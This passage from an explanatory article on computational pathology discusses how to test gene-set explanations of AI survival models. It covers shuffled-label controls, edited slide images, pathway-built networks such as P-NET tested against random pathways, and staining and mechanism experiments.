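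For fat cells, the same calculation gives only 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.11, well short of 0.28, and the second model shows a similar correlation. This makes fat the best candidate for further testing, but it isn't proof, because both models predict death and the expression of any gene linked to death will tend to correlate with both scores.

The shuffling must stay within hospitals, as it must when a researcher shuffles patients in an enrichment test. In the pinkness example, a retrained model could then still learn to associate pinker slides with more deaths. Nearly every shuffled run would therefore reproduce the difference in low-oxygen genes, and the low-oxygen explanation would correctly fail the test.

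These controls take little computing time for models like HIBRID, because only the small second network needs retraining. With five-fold cross-validation, 99 shuffles require 495 training runs. At five minutes per run, that is about 41 hours on one processor. Twenty shuffles would take about eight hours and allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, which is low enough when testing one gene set but not three. The stage-and-grade score takes minutes. A second model of equal accuracy can take weeks to develop, unless another team has already published one.

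### Changing the tissue in the image

To test the model claim by editing the image, a researcher first has to translate the gene set into something visible on the slide. Fat-cell genes suggest fat, and EMT genes suggest connective tissue or scattered cancer cells. A gene set for a signalling pathway may have no known appearance, in which case editing images can't test the model claim and the researcher should make only the difference claim.

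Generative image models can now make such edits. *CPathOGen* (2026) describes one that can change where tissue lies, what its cells look like, or how the stain looks. The team checks that each generated image contains the requested change before running the pathology model on it and recording how the prediction changes. This check is necessary because an unchanged score is uninformative if the edit failed.

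An experiment of this kind could settle a question that Wulczyn and colleagues left open, which is whether their network responded to the fat, the small groups of cancer cells, or both together. Suppose a researcher takes 50 slides with cancer cells next to fat and makes three edited versions of each:

| Edit | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Replace the fat next to the cancer cells with connective tissue | −0.40 standard deviations |
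| Regenerate the same tiles without asking for a change | −0.10 |
| Replace an equal area of fat far from the cancer cells | −0.12 |

In the middle row, processing by the image generator lowers the score by 0.10, whatever the content. With that 0.10 subtracted, removing the fat in contact with cancer lowers the score by 0.30, and removing fat elsewhere lowers it by 0.02. This would mean the model responds to contact between fat and cancer rather than to fat in general. Changing only the stain would test for the pinkness problem.

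If removing a feature doesn't change the score, the model may still use that feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input that is either 0 or 1. Two parts of a system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off only A or only B doesn't change the output, although the system uses both. But when the input is 0, forcing A to 1 changes the output to 1. A slide model could similarly recognise an invasive tumour either by its contact with fat or by its ragged edge, so removing one of these features would have little effect. The researcher should therefore also add the feature to slides that lack it.

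*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that edited images can also contain artefacts or unrealistic textures, and can break biological rules about the shape of nuclei or the organisation of tissue. A model's response to impossible tissue may not show how it scores real tumours. Experts have to check the edits, and generating them can take a lot of computing power. The review describes the approach as still emerging in pathology. Swapping real tiles between slides takes less computing power and can substitute for editing, as long as the model doesn't use the tiles' positions.

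Scores calculated from a few genes don't need this experiment, because anyone can read the formula. But the RNA levels of those genes may not reflect the process named in the explanation.

### Models with pathways built in

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by building gene sets into a neural network. Each hidden unit represents a gene or a pathway and receives connections only from the genes or smaller pathways that a database assigns to it. After training, researchers compute how important each unit was for the predictions and take the most important units as the explanation.

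The best-known example is P-NET, from 2021. It uses DNA changes in the tumours of 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish primary from metastatic cancer, and contains units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained it 50 times with different random starting weights. Accuracy hardly changed and many importance scores stayed similar, but others changed. In two of the layers, the unit that had originally ranked first came second. The problem was much worse in DTox, another pathway model, where the correlation between the importance scores of two retrained copies ranged from −0.98 to 0.98.

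They then gave P-NET artificial data in which every gene predicted the answer perfectly. Some units still consistently received higher importance scores than others. Because all the genes were equally informative, these differences had to come from the network's wiring. Units that receive information from many others, directly or indirectly, tend to score highly whatever the data. When the networks were retrained on shuffled labels, they predicted no better than chance, but their importance scores were still reproducible and correlated at 0.48 with those from networks trained on the real labels.

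Subtracting the shuffled-label scores from the real ones gives a better ranking. AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, scored well above its shuffled-label value, which fits its established role in prostate cancer. TP53, a gene with many known functions, fell below its shuffled-label value despite its high original score. MDM4 stayed above its shuffled-label value, and laboratory experiments in the P-NET study had already supported its role.

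Esser-Skala and Fortelny also trained P-NET on four different cancers. Correlations between cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 for the uncorrected importance scores and from −0.02 to 0.47 for the corrected ones. They conclude that the correction makes explanations more specific to each cancer, which is plausible, though subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations somewhat. Of 25 similar models they reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly, and only one had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels.

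Another control keeps the patients' data and randomises the pathways. In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) did this for 15 published models. They replaced the links between genes and pathways with random links, kept the number of genes in each pathway the same, and trained the original and randomised versions of each model 20 times each. None of the models was significantly more accurate with real pathways, and three were significantly more accurate with random ones.

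| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Random pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887 to 0.896 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |

P-NET has three random values because the team randomised the links between genes and pathways, the links between pathways, or both. Its results varied by about 0.02 from run to run, so the experiment can't rule out a small advantage for real pathways. But any advantage is much smaller than readers would expect if the biology were essential. Caranzano and colleagues think these models benefit mainly from having few connections, which makes overfitting less likely.

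Random pathways also led to many of the same genes. DeepKEGG's 100 most important features included 21 known to be related to tumours when the model used real pathways and 20 when it used random ones. So finding familiar cancer genes near the top of the list is not evidence that the pathways helped. This result suggests that the genes carry a signal that remains even when the pathways are random.

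Li, Hostallero and Emad (2023), in *Interpretable deep learning architectures for improving drug response prediction performance*, found much the same in models that predict how cancer cell lines respond to drugs. Random pathways performed about as well as real ones in most of the models, and an ordinary black-box network was often the most accurate. But real biology can help in some cases. When *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* shuffled the connections of a network based on T cell receptor signalling, predictions generally got worse. Before correction for the network's structure, however, known regulators of this signalling were about as prominent in the shuffled networks as in the original, partly because shuffling had not removed all the biological structure.

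Newer models have not settled whether biological grouping itself improves prediction. In *PathMoG*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) divided 7,595 genes into 354 KEGG pathways to predict survival in ten cancers. The average C-index was 0.708, compared with 0.643 when they put the same genes into one large graph. They credit the biological structure, but the large graph also lacked the step that weighs pathways against each other, and dividing the genes into any 354 groups might have helped. Repeating the test with random genes in each pathway would show whether the biological grouping matters. Wang, Tang and colleagues also support their explanations by showing that genes with high attention weights tend to differ in expression, which is evidence for a difference claim.

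In *ProtoPathway*, Gallagher-Syed, Pitzalis and colleagues (2026) combine slides with gene expression. Their model learns recurring tissue patterns and assigns a weight to each pairing of a pattern with one of 662 pathways. They call it "interpretable by design". But genes that belong to several pathways pass information between those pathways inside the network, so a unit labelled "DNA repair" can also carry information about other processes. The design also assumes that gene activity shapes the tissue, and the weights can't test that assumption.

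Training a model repeatedly can show whether such weights are at least stable. Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, trained 2,560 pathway models of breast cancer. Randomly switching off pathway units during training made the models agree more closely, but too much could make their predictions worse.

Building pathways into a model has one advantage over enrichment analysis. If a unit receives only cell-cycle genes and the score changes when the unit changes, the model uses those genes' measurements, which enrichment analysis can't show. But bulk expression of the genes still depends on tumour purity and on everything else that varies with it, so the unit may not measure the process in its label. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* adds that these models inherit other problems of enrichment analysis,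 such as having to choose between specific pathways with few genes and broad ones with many.

Twenty runs of the random-pathway control took Caranzano and colleagues seconds for one model and days for others. If a model is equally accurate with random pathways, its accuracy isn't evidence for the real ones. Its explanation could still be right, but it needs other evidence.

### Testing the mechanism claim

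Researchers rarely follow up an enrichment result for an image-based score by changing the suspected process and measuring what happens to the tumour. They more often look for the process in tissue.

In *DeepRisk network*, Tian, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained a stomach cancer risk model on slides from 1,120 patients at a Shanghai hospital. Its C-index for overall survival was 0.74 in 268 TCGA patients. GSEA linked the TCGA high-risk group to several immune signalling pathways. Estimates from bulk expression also suggested that the high-risk tumours contained more myeloid-derived suppressor cells, which restrain other immune cells.

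The team then stained tissue from six high-risk and six low-risk tumours for 18 proteins that mark types of immune cell or inhibit immune responses. High-risk tumours had more cells carrying both CD11b and CD11c, in the tumour and at its invading edge, and fewer B cells at the edge. The team interprets the cells carrying both proteins as suppressor cells. Within 50 micrometres of them, however, the high-risk group had more B cells, memory T cells and macrophages, which the team takes as a sign that the cells may interact.

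The staining strengthens the difference claim, because it measures proteins instead of RNA and shows where the cells are. But 12 tumours are very few for the 54 immune features the team measured. There are 924 ways to divide 12 tumours into two groups of six, so a two-sided test based on ranks can't give a p-value below 2/924, or about 0.002. A strict correction for 54 features would require a p-value below 0.0009. A t-test can reach that level, but it assumes that the measurements follow a bell curve, and six tumours per group are too few to check that assumption.

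The experiment also doesn't show whether the suppressor cells shorten patients' lives or merely gather in tumours that are already more dangerous, because nobody removed the cells or added more. Tian and colleagues call the lack of mechanistic insight a major limitation.

Spatial measurements can rule out some mechanisms before any animal experiments. If the EMT genes in high-risk tumours are active only in fibroblasts, their activity no longer supports the claim that cancer cells have become mobile. Finding the RNA in cancer cells would be consistent with that claim but wouldn't show that mobility worsens the outcome. Staining a dozen tumours is enough to look for large differences in where the genes are active, but comparing risk groups reliably requires many more patients.

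The next step is to reduce or block the process, as Shen and colleagues did with FABP4. This experiment also needs controls, because many of the strongest prognostic genes in Smith and Sheltzer's study are essential to all kinds of cells, and interfering with one often slows growth. Reducing several other genes with similar expression would show whether the effect is unusual, much as a prognostic signature has to outperform random ones. Restoring the gene's activity should also reverse the effect.

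The experimental system has to contain the proposed mechanism. Cancer cells alone in a dish can't show what suppressor cells do to a tumour, nor can human tumours in mice without a normal immune system. Testing Tian and colleagues' explanation would require something like blocking suppressor cells from entering stomach tumours in mice with working immune systems, then comparing tumour growth with that in untreated mice. This takes far more time and money than retraining a network 99 times, which is a good reason to run the control scores first.

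One negative result should make the mechanism claim less likely, but it does not rule it out. The treatment may have blocked the process only partly, another gene may have taken over, or the mouse tumour may differ from the human one. Repeated negative results in suitable systems are a reason to abandon the claim. The risk score, like Oncotype DX, can remain useful even if the mechanism claim is wrong.
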